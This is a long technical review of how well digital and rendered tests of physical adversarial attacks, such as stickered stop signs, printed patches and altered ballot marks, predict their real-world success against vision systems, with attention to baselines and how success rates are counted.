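# Do simulated physical adversarial attacks predict real-world failure rates?

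## What is being predicted, and how success is measured

A physical adversarial attack is an object, such as a sticker or a sign, designed to make a perception system err. A perception system turns camera images and other sensor data into a description of a machine's surroundings, such as a stop sign ahead or a pedestrian to the left. Most such systems now rely on neural networks, which learn to recognize things from large collections of example images. Since 2013 researchers have shown that changes too faint for a person to notice in an image file can make a network give the wrong answer, as Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri recount in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*. Those results don't establish whether, or how often, a printed object can do the same in front of a real camera.

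*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known case, an attack on a stop sign. The researchers put black and white stickers resembling graffiti on a real sign and photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. A network trained to classify road signs labeled it a 45 mph speed limit sign in every photograph and in 84.8 percent of the frames sampled from a video shot from a moving car. The sign and camera were real, but the researchers had built the network themselves and cropped each image to the sign by hand before classification. With a looser, partly random crop, the share labeled as a speed limit sign fell to 70 percent on average.

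In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) then ran the published pictures and videos through two off-the-shelf detectors. A detector must find the sign in the whole scene before naming it. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones, so the same stickers in the same footage caused near-certain failure or almost none, depending on the program.

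### From image file to vehicle action

Digital and rendered tests both use the image file of a sticker's pattern without printing it. In a digital test, the researcher inserts the file into a photograph and passes the result to the network, which receives every pixel exactly as computed. In a rendered test, software also tilts and shades the pattern to match the angle and lighting of the scene.

Eykholt and colleagues list several conditions that a physical attack has to survive. A printer can produce only some colors, and it reproduces even those with some error. Light and weather vary, and dirt may settle on the print or the camera lens. A camera in a moving car sees the print from a continuously changing distance and angle, which alters how much detail each image holds. The sensor may also fail to register very faint differences.

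Next the image reaches the detector. Lu and colleagues argue that detectors draw their boxes imprecisely, so the pattern's position within the box varies, and that close cropping removed much of this variation from the stop-sign experiment. A tracker then links detections across frames and can keep track of an object even if the detector misses it for a few frames. Some vehicles also use sensor fusion, which combines data from camera, radar and LiDAR (a laser rangefinder) into one estimate of the scene. A planner then chooses an action, and a controller turns the choice into braking and steering. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) models this sequence from detector to vehicle for a stop sign, and counts a violation only when the vehicle passes the stop line. By the paper's figures, a car at 30 mph needs about 15 meters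 to brake, so missing a sign at 40 meters need not cause a violation if the system detects it at 25.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of 53 papers on autonomous driving, describe one gap between the physical object and the pixels the network receives, and another between the network's error and the vehicle's behavior. A component-level result covers one model, is usually counted frame by frame, and doesn't show how the model's errors affect the vehicle's behavior. A system-level result covers the whole product, such as a sign that the dashboard never displays or a stop line that the vehicle crosses. In the survey, 90.5 percent of the works evaluated components and only 25.4 percent evaluated systems.

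Errors can grow or shrink as they pass through a system, so the system-level failure rate can be higher or lower than the component-level rate. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in another survey titled *SoK*, stress that a sensor error matters only if it survives fusion and the later stages, but they also describe how tracking can turn an intermittent error into a continuous one. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues likewise warn that tightly connected systems can amplify a perception error.

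What counts as success depends on the attacker's aim. A hiding attack is meant to stop a real object from being detected, while an appearing attack is meant to make the system detect an object that is not there. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie et al., 2024) found that many commercial cars use spatial memorization, which means they remember a detected sign until they pass its position. Against these cars, a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while an appearing attack has to succeed only once.

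An attack's success rate at each chance to detect a sign can differ greatly from its success rate over the whole approach. Suppose a car has ten chances to detect a sign and remembers it after a single detection. Treat the chances as independent, although they are not quite, since neighboring frames look alike. A hiding attack that works 90 percent of the time at each chance hides the sign for the whole approach only 35 percent of the time. An appearing attack that works only 10 percent of the time at each chance puts a false sign into memory 65 percent of the time.

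The stickered stop sign that is recognized as a speed limit sign fits neither label neatly, since the true object goes undetected and a false one is detected in its place. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) calls this an altering attack and counts it separately, requiring both that the true object disappear and that the intended false one appear.

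The word "physical" in a paper's title does not show how close its tests came to real-world conditions. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) applied all their patches digitally, and they state that "physical" refers to the threat they consider. In *Ethical Testing in the Real World*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2020) examined seven papers on hats, clothing and eyewear meant to defeat recognition. Six had tested on one to ten people, and the seventh did not report a number.

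### Counting an attack's successes

The attack success rate, in its strict sense, is the share of objects detected without the attack that the system misses or misreads with it:

attack success rate = (objects detected without the attack, and missed or misread with it) ÷ (objects detected without the attack)

Eykholt and colleagues used a version of this formula, counting an altered sign as a success only if the network had read the clean sign correctly from the same distance and angle. Many studies use a looser measure. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the most common measure in its field as successful attacks divided by all attack samples, regardless of what the system would have done without the attack.

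An invented example shows how the condition changes the success rate. A tester photographs a stop sign 100 times from various distances. Without a sticker, the detector finds the sign in 80 photographs and misses it in 20, mostly the distant ones. With the sticker, it misses the same 20 and 30 more. Dividing all 50 misses by all 100 photographs gives a success rate of 50 percent. Counting only the 80 photographs in which the detector found the sign without the sticker gives 30 out of 80, or 37.5 percent.

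If the tester adds 100 photographs taken from too far away for the detector to find the sign, with or without the sticker, the loose figure rises to 75 percent and the strict one stays at 37.5 percent, although the sticker is unchanged. This happened in the stop-sign tests by Wang, Luo and colleagues, where one older detector never found even the unaltered sign beyond 20 meters, but the reported success rate still included misses at those distances.

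The loose figure lacks a benign baseline, which is how often the system errs under the same conditions with no attack present. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, subtract this baseline and call the remainder "attack gain". In the invented example, the gain is 30 percentage points for the first 100 photographs but only 15 once the distant ones, which the system gets wrong even without an attack, are included. Subtraction can therefore make an attack look weaker than it is. Liang and colleagues object to subtraction for this reason and prefer the conditional form.

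They also add a stricter control. Because any patch hides part of the object, they count only images in which the model still finds the person under a plain gray patch of the same size. If a gray square alone made the invented detector miss 30 signs, including the original 20, the patterned sticker's success rate would be 20 of the remaining 70, or 29 percent. The calculations so far give figures from 15 to 75 for the same sticker, all of them correct. Two published rates are comparable only if the studies handled the baseline in the same way.

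The definition of a trial needs the same care. A thousand frames from one drive past one sign are closer to a single trial than to a thousand. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026), which studies driving systems built on models that process images and language together, adjusts its statistics for this and compares attack success with the rate of inappropriate actions when no patch is present. Both steps take little effort, and there seems to be little reason to omit them.

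A rate also depends on what the attacker knew. In a white-box test, the attacker has full access to the network's internals and can fit the attack to them, while in a black-box test the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. A common black-box method is transfer, which means making the attack with one model and trying it on another whose internals are unknown. The stop-sign result was white-box, and so are the attacks tested by Liang and colleagues. Makers of commercial products seldom publish their models, so transfer is the more realistic test of those products. Wang, Xie and colleagues found far lower transfer rates on commercial cars than earlier papers had reported for academic models.

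### Rate, ranking and feasibility

A simulated attack can "predict" a physical one in at least three senses, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

In the most demanding sense, a simulation predicts real-world failure only if it gives the right rate. Yuan and Zhang tested this by printing patches, fixing them to objects in seven real scenes, and photographing each scene about 300 times. They compared the photographs with flat digital overlays of the same patches, fitted to the same camera positions. Overall, the printed patches succeeded in 45.26 percent of views and the overlays in 51.72 percent, but these rates were close partly because errors in opposite directions canceled. From less than a meter away and more than 45 degrees to the side, the printed patches succeeded 0.19 percent of the time and the overlays 59.85 percent. At the same distance but nearly head-on, the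 printed patches did better, succeeding 62.57 percent of the time against 50.02 percent for the overlays.

The study covers only one image classifier, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models. Averages are a problem for any model, though, because an overall rate depends on the mix of views tested, and a real camera will capture a different mix. Yuan and Zhang propose reporting an "operational envelope", the set of viewing conditions under which a given patch works.

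Even if simulation gets the failure rates wrong, it might still rank attacks or models correctly, which would be enough to choose the more robust of two detectors. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) printed and scanned 144,000 altered ballot marks, using six types of attack on four models. One attack made a widely used type of network misread every mark on screen, but none after printing and scanning. Another fooled the same network on only half the marks on screen, but still fooled it on 29 percent in print. Ranking these two attacks by their digital results would have wrongly identified the first as more dangerous in print. The researchers cleaned the scans before classification, which may account for some of the loss. But scanning a flat sheet is a much gentler test than a street, because the distance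 and angle don't change.

The least demanding sense is feasibility, or whether an attack can work at all. A run of failures can't rule this out, but one well-controlled physical success is enough to establish it. Lu and colleagues wrote in 2017 that there was no evidence of a physical pattern that could fool a detector, though they qualified the claim with "currently" in their title. Eykholt and colleagues soon reported that an improved version of their method could do it. A digital success is weaker evidence than either physical result, as the ballot marks show. The digital result also isn't always the attacker's best case, since the head-on patches in Yuan and Zhang's trials worked better in print than on screen.

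### Failure under attack and failure in use

Even a perfect forecast of the attack success rate would not be a forecast of how often a product fails on the road. The success rate is conditional: it describes what happens when an attack is present. The failure rate in ordinary use also depends on how often attacks occur and on how often the system fails without one:

failure rate in use = (share of encounters with an attack × failure rate under attack) + (share without × failure rate without)

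Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a car fails to respond to 2 percent of ordinary stop signs and 40 percent of stickered ones, and that one sign in 100,000 carries a sticker. The overall failure rate is then 2.0004 percent. If the failure rate on stickered signs were 20 percent instead, the overall rate would be 2.0002 percent. Fleet records could not reveal this difference, and ordinary signs would account for nearly all the failures. For drivers at a junction with a stickered sign, however, the relevant rate is 40 percent. Attackers also choose where to act, so an average over all signs can understate the danger in the places where an attack would do the most damage.

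Risk assessors in computer security already separate these quantities. Under SP 800-30, a guide from NIST, the US standards institute, they estimate how likely someone is to start an attack and how likely the attack is to cause harm once started, then combine the two into an overall likelihood, according to the FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30*. Kamal and colleagues do something similar for elections, treating the share of ballots that an attacker has tampered with as a separate quantity. However, their formula assumes that tampering always works on a bubble the voter left blank, so it does not use the success rates they measured in print. Studies of attack success supply only the likelihood that an attack works once started. Neither a simulator nor a test track can measure how often people place adversarial objects in front of working systems.

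## The same attack tested on screen and in print

The most direct check on a digital success rate is a paired trial. Researchers test an attack as an image file, then print it, photograph the print and run the photographs through the same network. A good trial also includes photographs of the unaltered object, to measure how often the network errs without an attack. Researchers have run paired trials since 2016, and the reported loss of effectiveness in print ranges from none to nearly total. Many of the trials are incomplete, which explains some of this variation.

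### The dispute of 2016 to 2018

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether a network would still misread altered images through a camera. They printed clean and altered versions of the images on the same sheets and photographed the sheets with a phone, roughly straight on, in normal indoor light. Software cropped out each image. Every condition used 102 randomly chosen images. The table gives the share that the network classified correctly under three attack methods, each at the largest change the researchers printed. The drop is the clean figure minus the attacked one, in percentage points.

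| Attack method | Clean file | Attacked file | Drop on screen | Clean photo | Attacked photo | Drop in photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 85.3% | 36.3% | 49.0 | 79.8% | 36.4% | 43.4 |
| Basic iterative | 81.4% | 28.4% | 53.0 | 72.9% | 49.0% | 23.9 |
| Least-likely class | 79.4% | 1.0% | 78.4 | 71.1% | 60.0% | 11.1 |

The three attacks' order of effectiveness reversed between screen and print. The least-likely-class method went from most effective to least, while the fast method lost very little of its effectiveness. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods rely on subtler changes, which photographing is more likely to destroy.

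They also introduced a measure called the destruction rate. It covers only images that the network classifies correctly in clean form:

destruction rate = (images misclassified as files but classified correctly once photographed) ÷ (images misclassified as files)

For the attacks in the table, the destruction rate was 12.5 percent with the fast method and 72.2 percent with the least-likely-class method. The researchers then repeated the test with images picked to favor the attacker, all of which had fooled the network on screen with at least 80 percent confidence. The destruction rate for the least-likely-class method rose to 87.5 percent, so fooling the network with high confidence on screen did not indicate that this attack would still work when photographed.

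All these photographs were taken from roughly one position. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) objected in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a car sees a sign from a changing distance and angle. They altered 100 images of stop signs, printed them on A4 paper, photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 meters, and ran the YOLO detector on the photographs. Under the attack that worked best close up, YOLO found 29 percent of the altered signs at 0.5 meters, compared with 65 percent of the unaltered ones. At 1.5 meters, it found 27 percent of the altered signs and 28 percent of the unaltered ones, so the attack had almost no effect at that distance.

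The group also attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove toward it several times with a camera on the windshield. YOLO rarely misread the altered signs. In one run it identified a sign as a sports ball in two frames, which the researchers attributed mostly to ordinary detector error. They wrote that adversarial examples might be "a curiosity with little practical impact" if nobody could make a pattern that worked under most viewing conditions.

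This evidence is weakened by how often YOLO missed signs that had not been attacked. At 1.5 meters it missed 72 percent of the ordinary prints, leaving only 28 percent for the attack to hide. On screen, it found only 11 percent of the unaltered signs once the researchers had cropped them. The attack reduced that to zero, raising the miss rate by 11 points, compared with 36 points in print at half a meter. Lu and colleagues ran only one informal test of angle, and acknowledged that their way of attacking a detector was not ideal and may have produced weak examples.

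Some attackers design their patterns to tolerate changes in viewpoint, light and color. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, tested such attacks on three-dimensional objects. They rendered 200 altered objects in 100 random poses each, and the network gave the attacker's chosen label in 83.4 percent of views on average. They then 3D-printed an altered turtle and an altered baseball in color and photographed each 100 times from many viewpoints. The network classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and the baseball as an espresso in 59. It classified the turtle correctly in only 2 photographs and the baseball in 10, although it classified the unaltered prints correctly every time.

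The figures of 83.4 and 82 percent aren't directly comparable, though they are close. The first is an average over 200 objects whose results varied widely, and two printed objects are too few to test it. Athalye and colleagues had also prepared the printed objects for disturbances, such as color errors in printing, that the rendered test left out. The network recognized unaltered objects in 68.8 percent of rendered views and in all the photographs, which suggests that ordinary objects were harder to recognize in the simulated views than in the real ones.

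The other reply was the work on the stickered stop sign by Eykholt and colleagues. They also tested a subtler design printed as a poster, which succeeded in every frame they sampled from a drive-by video. The network classified an unaltered sign correctly in every frame of two comparison videos. Together, these results show that the attack was feasible against this classifier, but they don't show how well a digital test would have predicted its success rate. The team shared its data with Lu and colleagues for their rejoinder about detectors.

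The critics, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), then built their own attack on detectors in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They designed three altered stop signs to fool the Faster R-CNN detector. They first inserted the patterns digitally into video of real signs, then printed them, stuck them to a real sign and drove past. The table shows how often the detector found a sign. In the on-screen test, it found the unaltered signs in every frame.

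| Pattern | Altered sign, on screen | Altered sign, printed | Ordinary sign nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 110 frames (1%) | 121 of 185 (65%) | 109 of 187 (58%) |
| 2 | 10 of 110 (9%) | 86 of 201 (43%) | 77 of 159 (48%) |
| 3 | 1 of 40 (3%) | 78 of 209 (37%) | 151 of 205 (74%) |

The first pattern reduced detection in print, though much less than its near-perfect digital result would suggest. Against trees, where the detector nearly always found the ordinary sign, the first pattern cut detection from 99 to 72 percent and the third, the most heavily altered, from 92 to 17 percent. In the totals above, only the third sign worked, and the detector found the first more often than the ordinary sign. That comparison is skewed because the ordinary sign was smaller, at 20 inches against 30, and hard to detect against the sky. In the tests of the first two patterns, the detector found the ordinary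 sign in only 4 of 143 frames at far and medium distance with sky behind it.

Lu and colleagues then fitted a logistic regression, which models how each factor changes the odds of an outcome, to the digital and physical results together. The choice of detector mattered most, because attacks made for Faster R-CNN often failed against YOLO. Whether the attack was digital or physical came second, with digital attacks more effective. The apparent size of the sign came third, since nearby signs were hard to hide. The researchers report only this order, not the size or uncertainty of each effect. The data come from three patterns and many near-identical frames, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. Still, it suggests that a digital test can mislead more when it uses the wrong detector.

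### Tracing the losses

By the end of 2017, both sides had to explain attacks that had worked physically. The open questions were how much of a digital effect to expect in print and why the rest disappeared. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019) studied this with patches meant to hide people from detectors. Its digital results use average precision, a score out of 100 that is higher when a detector finds more real objects with fewer false alarms. On people, the detector YOLOv2 scored 63.6 with no patch, 48.0 with a plain gray patch and 10.7 with a patch made against it. Covering part of the body therefore accounts for about 16 points of the 53-point drop.

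The team printed ten patches as posters, including plain and decorative controls, and photographed people holding them at 15 locations. The full set of 630 photographs also included people holding no poster. The team counted an attack as a full success only when the detector drew no box around the person, and as a partial success when the box covered less than half of the body. Patches that worked well on screen tended to work well on posters, but they were less effective in print. The same patch did poorly when held upside down, which indicates that the specific pattern mattered, not just its general look.

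Wu and colleagues considered three explanations for the loss. The camera's pixels and file compression might alter the pattern, the digital test might overstate the attack's success because of artifacts at the edge of a pasted patch, or a large print might differ from the file in color and texture. To separate them, the team made "paper dolls" by printing 20 photographs of people and laying small printed patches on top, then photographed the result. This kept the original scenes and replaced the large posters with small, faithful prints. The attacks did only slightly better than on posters, so the team concluded that the imaging process was the main cause.

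The experiment makes large-format printing an unlikely cause, but it doesn't isolate the camera's effect. A paper patch on a paper photograph also lacks the artificial edge of a pasted one, so that edge remains a possible explanation. The researchers judged the small prints to be faithful, with no color measurements to support the claim. The team also tested cloth, taking 360 photographs, some of people wearing patterned shirts and some without. The best shirts succeeded about half the time against YOLOv2 but transferred poorly to other detectors.

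An attack can lose most of its effect when it is shown on a screen and recaptured by a camera, without being printed. In *Attacking CNN-based anti-spoofing face authentication in the physical domain*, Zhang, Tondi and Barni (2019) tested attacks on a login system that checks whether a camera is seeing a live face or a picture of one. They took 160 face images that the check had rejected and altered them with five standard methods at two strengths. The altered images passed the check 77 to 100 percent of the time as files, and 9 to 42 percent of the time when shown on a monitor and recaptured with a phone. Six of the ten recapture rates were below 30 percent. An attack designed for recapture passed 100 percent of the time as a file and 75 or 82.5 percent of the time through the phone, depending on its strength.

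The digital rate covers only the spoof check, while the recaptured images also had to pass face detection and recognition. This difference hardly matters for the recapture attack, since at least 93 percent of its failures occurred at the spoof check. A more serious limit on the comparison is that the spoof check is designed to detect traces of recapture, and showing an image on a monitor adds those traces again. Road-sign networks are not designed to detect these traces, so the losses in this study may be unusually large.

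Even the successful attack's results varied widely from person to person. At the greater strength, none of the 20 images of one person failed, while 12 of the 20 images of another did. A single image succeeded 82.5 percent of the time, but Zhang and colleagues calculated that an attacker allowed three attempts would get in about 97 percent of the time on average. A rate per photograph can therefore understate the risk to a system that allows retries.

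### Newer results

*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports one of the largest recent drops in a patch's effect between screen and print. Biton, Shams and colleagues tested patches for five objects, including a car, a stop sign and a cup, on two detectors with the camera half a meter away. The detectors' average confidence in the correct object was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with the patch inserted digitally and 0.90 with the same patch printed on a professional machine, so the printed patch lowered confidence by less than a quarter as much as the digital one.

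However, confidence and success rate can lead to different conclusions. If a detector reported any object it recognized with a confidence of at least 0.5, the digital patches would have hidden the object in only two of the ten pairings of detector and object, and the printed patches in none. Because the attacks were modest even on screen, the trial provides little evidence of how much a strong attack would lose in print. Biton and colleagues give the clean confidence for each object, but no result for a plain printed patch of the same size. They were also arguing for a different kind of attack, which uses a projector, and a poor result for printed patches helped their argument.

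Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, report a much smaller loss for patches on traffic signs. The success rate against the network the patches were made for peaked at 84.1 percent on screen and was 78.3 percent in print. The team took 18 photographs for each category of sign, at three distances and three angles. All four networks in the study classified the clean prints correctly, which is a better baseline than most papers offer.

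The 84.1 percent covers all the test images, but the 78.3 percent covers only printed examples that the team chose for how well they had worked across networks. Examples chosen this way had fooled the network they were made for almost every time on screen. The 78.3 percent should therefore be compared with a digital rate close to 100 percent, which makes the loss closer to 20 points than 6. The same prints fooled the other three networks 43 to 52 percent of the time. The team photographed small A4 prints from at most 1.5 meters away and cropped the photographs to the sign before classification, so the test leaves out the detection step.

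*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) states that its patches keep high success rates in real scenes. Its digital tests are thorough. On one standard image collection, three detectors scored an average of 54.2 with a gray patch and 28.3 with the paper's patch. For the physical tests, the paper gives only example pictures, some of them before-and-after comparisons, with no success rate, number of trials or measured baseline. The pictures are evidence that the attack can work in real scenes, but they cannot show how much of the digital effect carried over.

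In one older study, *GRAPHITE* (2020), attacks succeeded more often in physical tests than in simulation. The study tested two altered stop signs on a traffic-sign classifier. The attacks succeeded 86 and 79 percent of the time under simulated changes of view, and in 97.5 and 82.1 percent of video frames taken from a moving car. This could be because the simulation included harder views than the car encountered, so it does not necessarily mean that printing strengthened the attack.

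The design of the attack explains much of the spread in these results. Singh, Araki and Kakizaki (2022), in *Powerful Physical Adversarial Examples Against Practical Face Recognition Systems*, printed altered face images that had already succeeded on screen. Depending on the design, between 24 and 89 percent of them still worked in print. The percentages are rough because each design had only ten printed examples, with about 20 usable photographs of each. Still, sampling error alone is unlikely to produce so wide a range. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeats the print-and-photograph experiment of Kurakin and colleagues with 113 phone photographs. The network classified the purely digital attacks correctly again once they were printed, but versions prepared for printing often reduced its accuracy to zero.

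No single correction can therefore convert a digital success rate into a physical one. A digital test that leaves out physical variation can greatly overstate the physical success of an attack that wasn't designed to tolerate it. For attacks that were, the success rate often drops by 25 percentage points or less in physical tests, and sometimes it doesn't drop at all. But many of these figures come from the attacks' designers, who chose which examples to print and the conditions for testing them.

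### Which causes have experiments isolated?

To isolate a cause, an experimenter has to change one condition, hold the others fixed and rerun the network. By that standard, the evidence is good for distance, partial for angle and light, and poor for print color and motion blur.

Biton and colleagues measured how much printing and camera noise change pixel values. They compared three digital patches with photographs of their printed versions, using three cameras, and found that 99.34 percent of pixels differed. They also photographed an unchanging laboratory scene every 30 seconds and found that an average of 78.26 percent of pixels differed between successive photographs. These percentages exaggerate the problem because they count even slight changes. The largest change in any pixel is more informative. On a scale of 0 to 255, it averaged 221 between the digital patches and the photographs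 of their prints, but only 75 between successive photographs of the scene. Printing seems to have altered pixels far more than camera noise did, although the print comparison also includes the camera's own errors.

These measurements describe the disturbance but not its effect on detection, because the researchers did not correct the colors alone, or remove the noise alone, and test the detectors again. Other teams disagree about which step matters more. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* names printing distortion as the major obstacle, while Wu and colleagues blame the imaging process. Both may be right about their own attacks, since the first uses changes too faint to notice and the second uses bold patterns on a poster. The monitor experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows that large losses can occur without printing. A direct test would be to print the same pattern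 on several printers and photograph each copy with one camera in one position.

Kurakin and colleagues isolated some camera effects in software by applying one disturbance at a time to 1,000 altered images. Blur, random noise and file compression could each disrupt many of the attacks, with destruction rates as high as 80 to 90 percent for the iterative methods. No single disturbance destroyed every attack. These tests give clear evidence that the disturbances caused the attacks to fail, but only for faint changes to whole images. A bold patch may respond differently.

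**Light.** In the same software test, changes in brightness and contrast destroyed less than 5 percent of attacks made with the fast and basic iterative methods, and less than 20 percent of those made with the least-likely-class method. Real light also creates glare, shadows and color casts, which a uniform change in brightness doesn't reproduce. Singh and colleagues photographed their prints at two brightness levels and under two colors of white light, but they pooled the results, so the separate effects of brightness and color are unknown.

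The drive-by tests with Faster R-CNN show how easily lighting can distort a comparison. The team made a darker and a brighter version of the most heavily altered sign. The detector found the darker one in 50 percent of frames and the brighter one in 23 percent. But it also found the ordinary sign nearby in 94 percent of frames in the first case and only 51 percent in the second, so the viewing conditions had evidently changed too, and the brightness of the print may not explain the whole difference.

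Distance is the best-documented cause, because several teams have photographed the same prints from different distances. Some attacks work better close up and others from farther away. In the A4 experiment by Lu and colleagues, the attack made against YOLO worked at half a meter and failed at 1.5 meters, probably because the camera could no longer resolve its fine pattern. An attack made against a classifier, with a coarser pattern, did relatively better from farther away. At half a meter, YOLO detected 47 percent of the signs with the coarser pattern, compared with 67 percent of clean signs. At 1.5 meters, it detected 7 percent, compared with 30 percent of clean signs. This result comes from only 30 images. In the group's later drive-by tests, the large altered signs also tended to work at a distance and fail close up.

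Ji and colleagues found that success fell with distance, but they note that their small prints also lost image quality as the camera moved back. The number of pixels the network receives from a sign depends on the sign's size and the camera's lens and resolution as well as on distance, so results at a given distance from tests with an A4 sheet do not carry over directly to a full-sized road sign.

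**Angle.** Ji and colleagues found little difference between photographs taken straight on and those taken 15 degrees to either side. In wider-ranging trials by Yuan and Zhang, printed patches almost never worked at close range from angles beyond 45 degrees. Both findings could hold if patches work at small angles and fail at large ones, but the studies used different patches and networks, and neither identifies the angle at which patches stop working. Zhang and colleagues varied the angle by up to 20 degrees, and Singh and colleagues moved the camera through an arc of about 45 degrees, but neither team reports results by angle.

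None of these trials isolates the effect of motion blur. The software test by Kurakin and colleagues used Gaussian blur, which softens an image equally in all directions, whereas motion smears it along the direction of travel. Singh and colleagues removed blurry photographs before testing, which would tend to hide any effect of motion blur. Eykholt and colleagues and *GRAPHITE* both report attacks that succeeded in drive-by tests, so a moving camera does not by itself defeat every attack. But distance, angle and motion all changed together in those videos. Measuring the effect of blur would require photographing one print from the same positions with the camera still and then moving.

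## Patches rendered into real photographs and simulators

Rendered tests use software to draw a patch as a camera in the scene should see it. Some researchers render patches into photographs of real streets, while others build the whole street in a driving simulator. Both methods can test every attack from exactly the same thousands of views. Printing and photographing every patch is slower, and two photographs rarely share exactly the same light and camera position. Pasting a flat patch into an image file is quick but leaves out most of what changes a print's appearance outdoors. The reliability of rendered tests depends on the quality of the rendering, and few teams have compared their renderings with printed patches.

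### Real signs with simulated stickers

Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, built the first large benchmark that renders patches onto real road signs. It covers 14,651 signs in 8,433 street photographs. For each sign, the team stored two adjustments. One uses the sign's outline to tilt and stretch a patch so that it appears to lie flat on the sign. The other imitates the light. Software compares the sign's colors in the photograph with those of a clean drawing of the same sign, and derives a contrast factor and a brightness shift:

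rendered color = contrast × patch color + brightness

A patch on a shaded sign therefore comes out dim and low in contrast. The benchmark gives patch sizes in inches, so the team had to assume a standard American size for each type of sign, although the photographs come from around the world.

A revision in August 2023 expanded the main benchmark to 100 types of sign. The original version, which sorts signs into 11 groups by shape and size, is now called REAP-S. Hingun and colleagues used REAP-S to check the common shortcut of testing patches on a single drawing of a sign instead of on photographs. For this synthetic test, they placed one drawing per group at random positions on street backgrounds and rotated it by up to 15 degrees.

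They tested three detectors, each in an ordinary version and a version adversarially trained on images containing patches. The attacks were white-box, with one patch for each group of signs. An attack succeeded if the detector missed or misread a sign that it had detected without the patch. The table gives average success rates in percent, with the synthetic result first and the REAP-S result second.

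| Detector | Small patch | Medium patch | Large patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1 / 39.2 | 88.3 / 56.1 | 99.6 / 82.0 |
| YOLOF | 88.6 / 38.9 | 91.1 / 52.8 | 100.0 / 86.1 |
| DINO | 56.9 / 28.0 | 72.6 / 38.4 | 96.4 / 83.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 43.9 / 5.1 | 77.3 / 23.5 | 98.8 / 53.6 |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 73.4 / 12.7 | 81.7 / 34.7 | 98.9 / 64.3 |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 22.6 / 0.1 | 33.9 / 0.1 | 52.7 / 4.3 |

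The synthetic test gave a higher attack success rate than REAP-S every time, but the ratio between the two varied. With the small patch, the success rate against ordinary Faster R-CNN on REAP-S was a little over half the synthetic rate. The same ratio would predict a success rate of about 24 percent against the adversarially trained version, but the measured rate was 5.1 percent. With the large patch, the REAP-S rates against the ordinary detectors were more than 80 percent of the synthetic rates.

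The share of signs each detector missed without patches differed by less than two percentage points between the two tests, so the gap did not arise because one set of signs was harder to detect. However, the team made a separate set of patches for each test. When they tried the patches made for synthetic signs on the real photographs, the success rate against adversarially trained Faster R-CNN was only 2.7 percent. For that detector, the table therefore understates how far the success rate falls when patches move from synthetic to real signs.

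Hingun and colleagues conclude that patch attacks on road signs are less effective than researchers had believed. Their results for the small patch, 10 inches square, support this conclusion, but those for the large patch don't. The large patch, made of two 10-by-20-inch pieces, succeeded on 82 to 86 percent of signs against the ordinary detectors. They note that it is about the size of the patches in earlier stop-sign studies, which also reported high success rates.

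The results for adversarially trained DINO also need caution. On REAP-S it missed 6.1 percent of signs without patches but only 1.1 percent with the small patch. The researchers suspect that it had overfitted to some of the patches, in which case its low miss rate under attack would be a poor guide to how it handles new attacks. They tried several other attacks and none did much better, but they still call for more research before anyone relies on the result.

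Leaving out the lighting adjustment raised the attack success rate by 23 percentage points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN. Replacing the full perspective adjustment with simpler ways of fitting the patch to the sign had a much smaller effect. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed few attacks in the software tests by Kurakin and colleagues, but those attacks were faint changes to whole images, whereas a bold patch pasted in without adjustment can be far brighter than the sign around it.

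The finding about geometry comes from comparing methods of fitting a patch to the same photographed signs. The team did not compare head-on views with steep ones, and viewing angle can still decide whether an attack succeeds, as it did in the printed trials by Yuan and Zhang. REAP's lighting model applies one contrast factor and one brightness shift to the whole patch, so it cannot reproduce glare or a shadow across half of a sign.

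### Rates and rankings

Hingun and colleagues say that success on synthetic signs is "not predictive" of success on their benchmark. The table supports this for success rates. They also apply the claim to rankings, because the results for individual groups of signs show no clear relationship between the two tests.

Averages over all the groups are more consistent. The paper does not give a rank correlation for the 18 pairs in the table, but it works out at about 0.91 (1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship). Averaging may help by smoothing out chance variation in small groups such as the pentagonal signs, of which REAP-S has only 133, compared with 7,971 circular ones.

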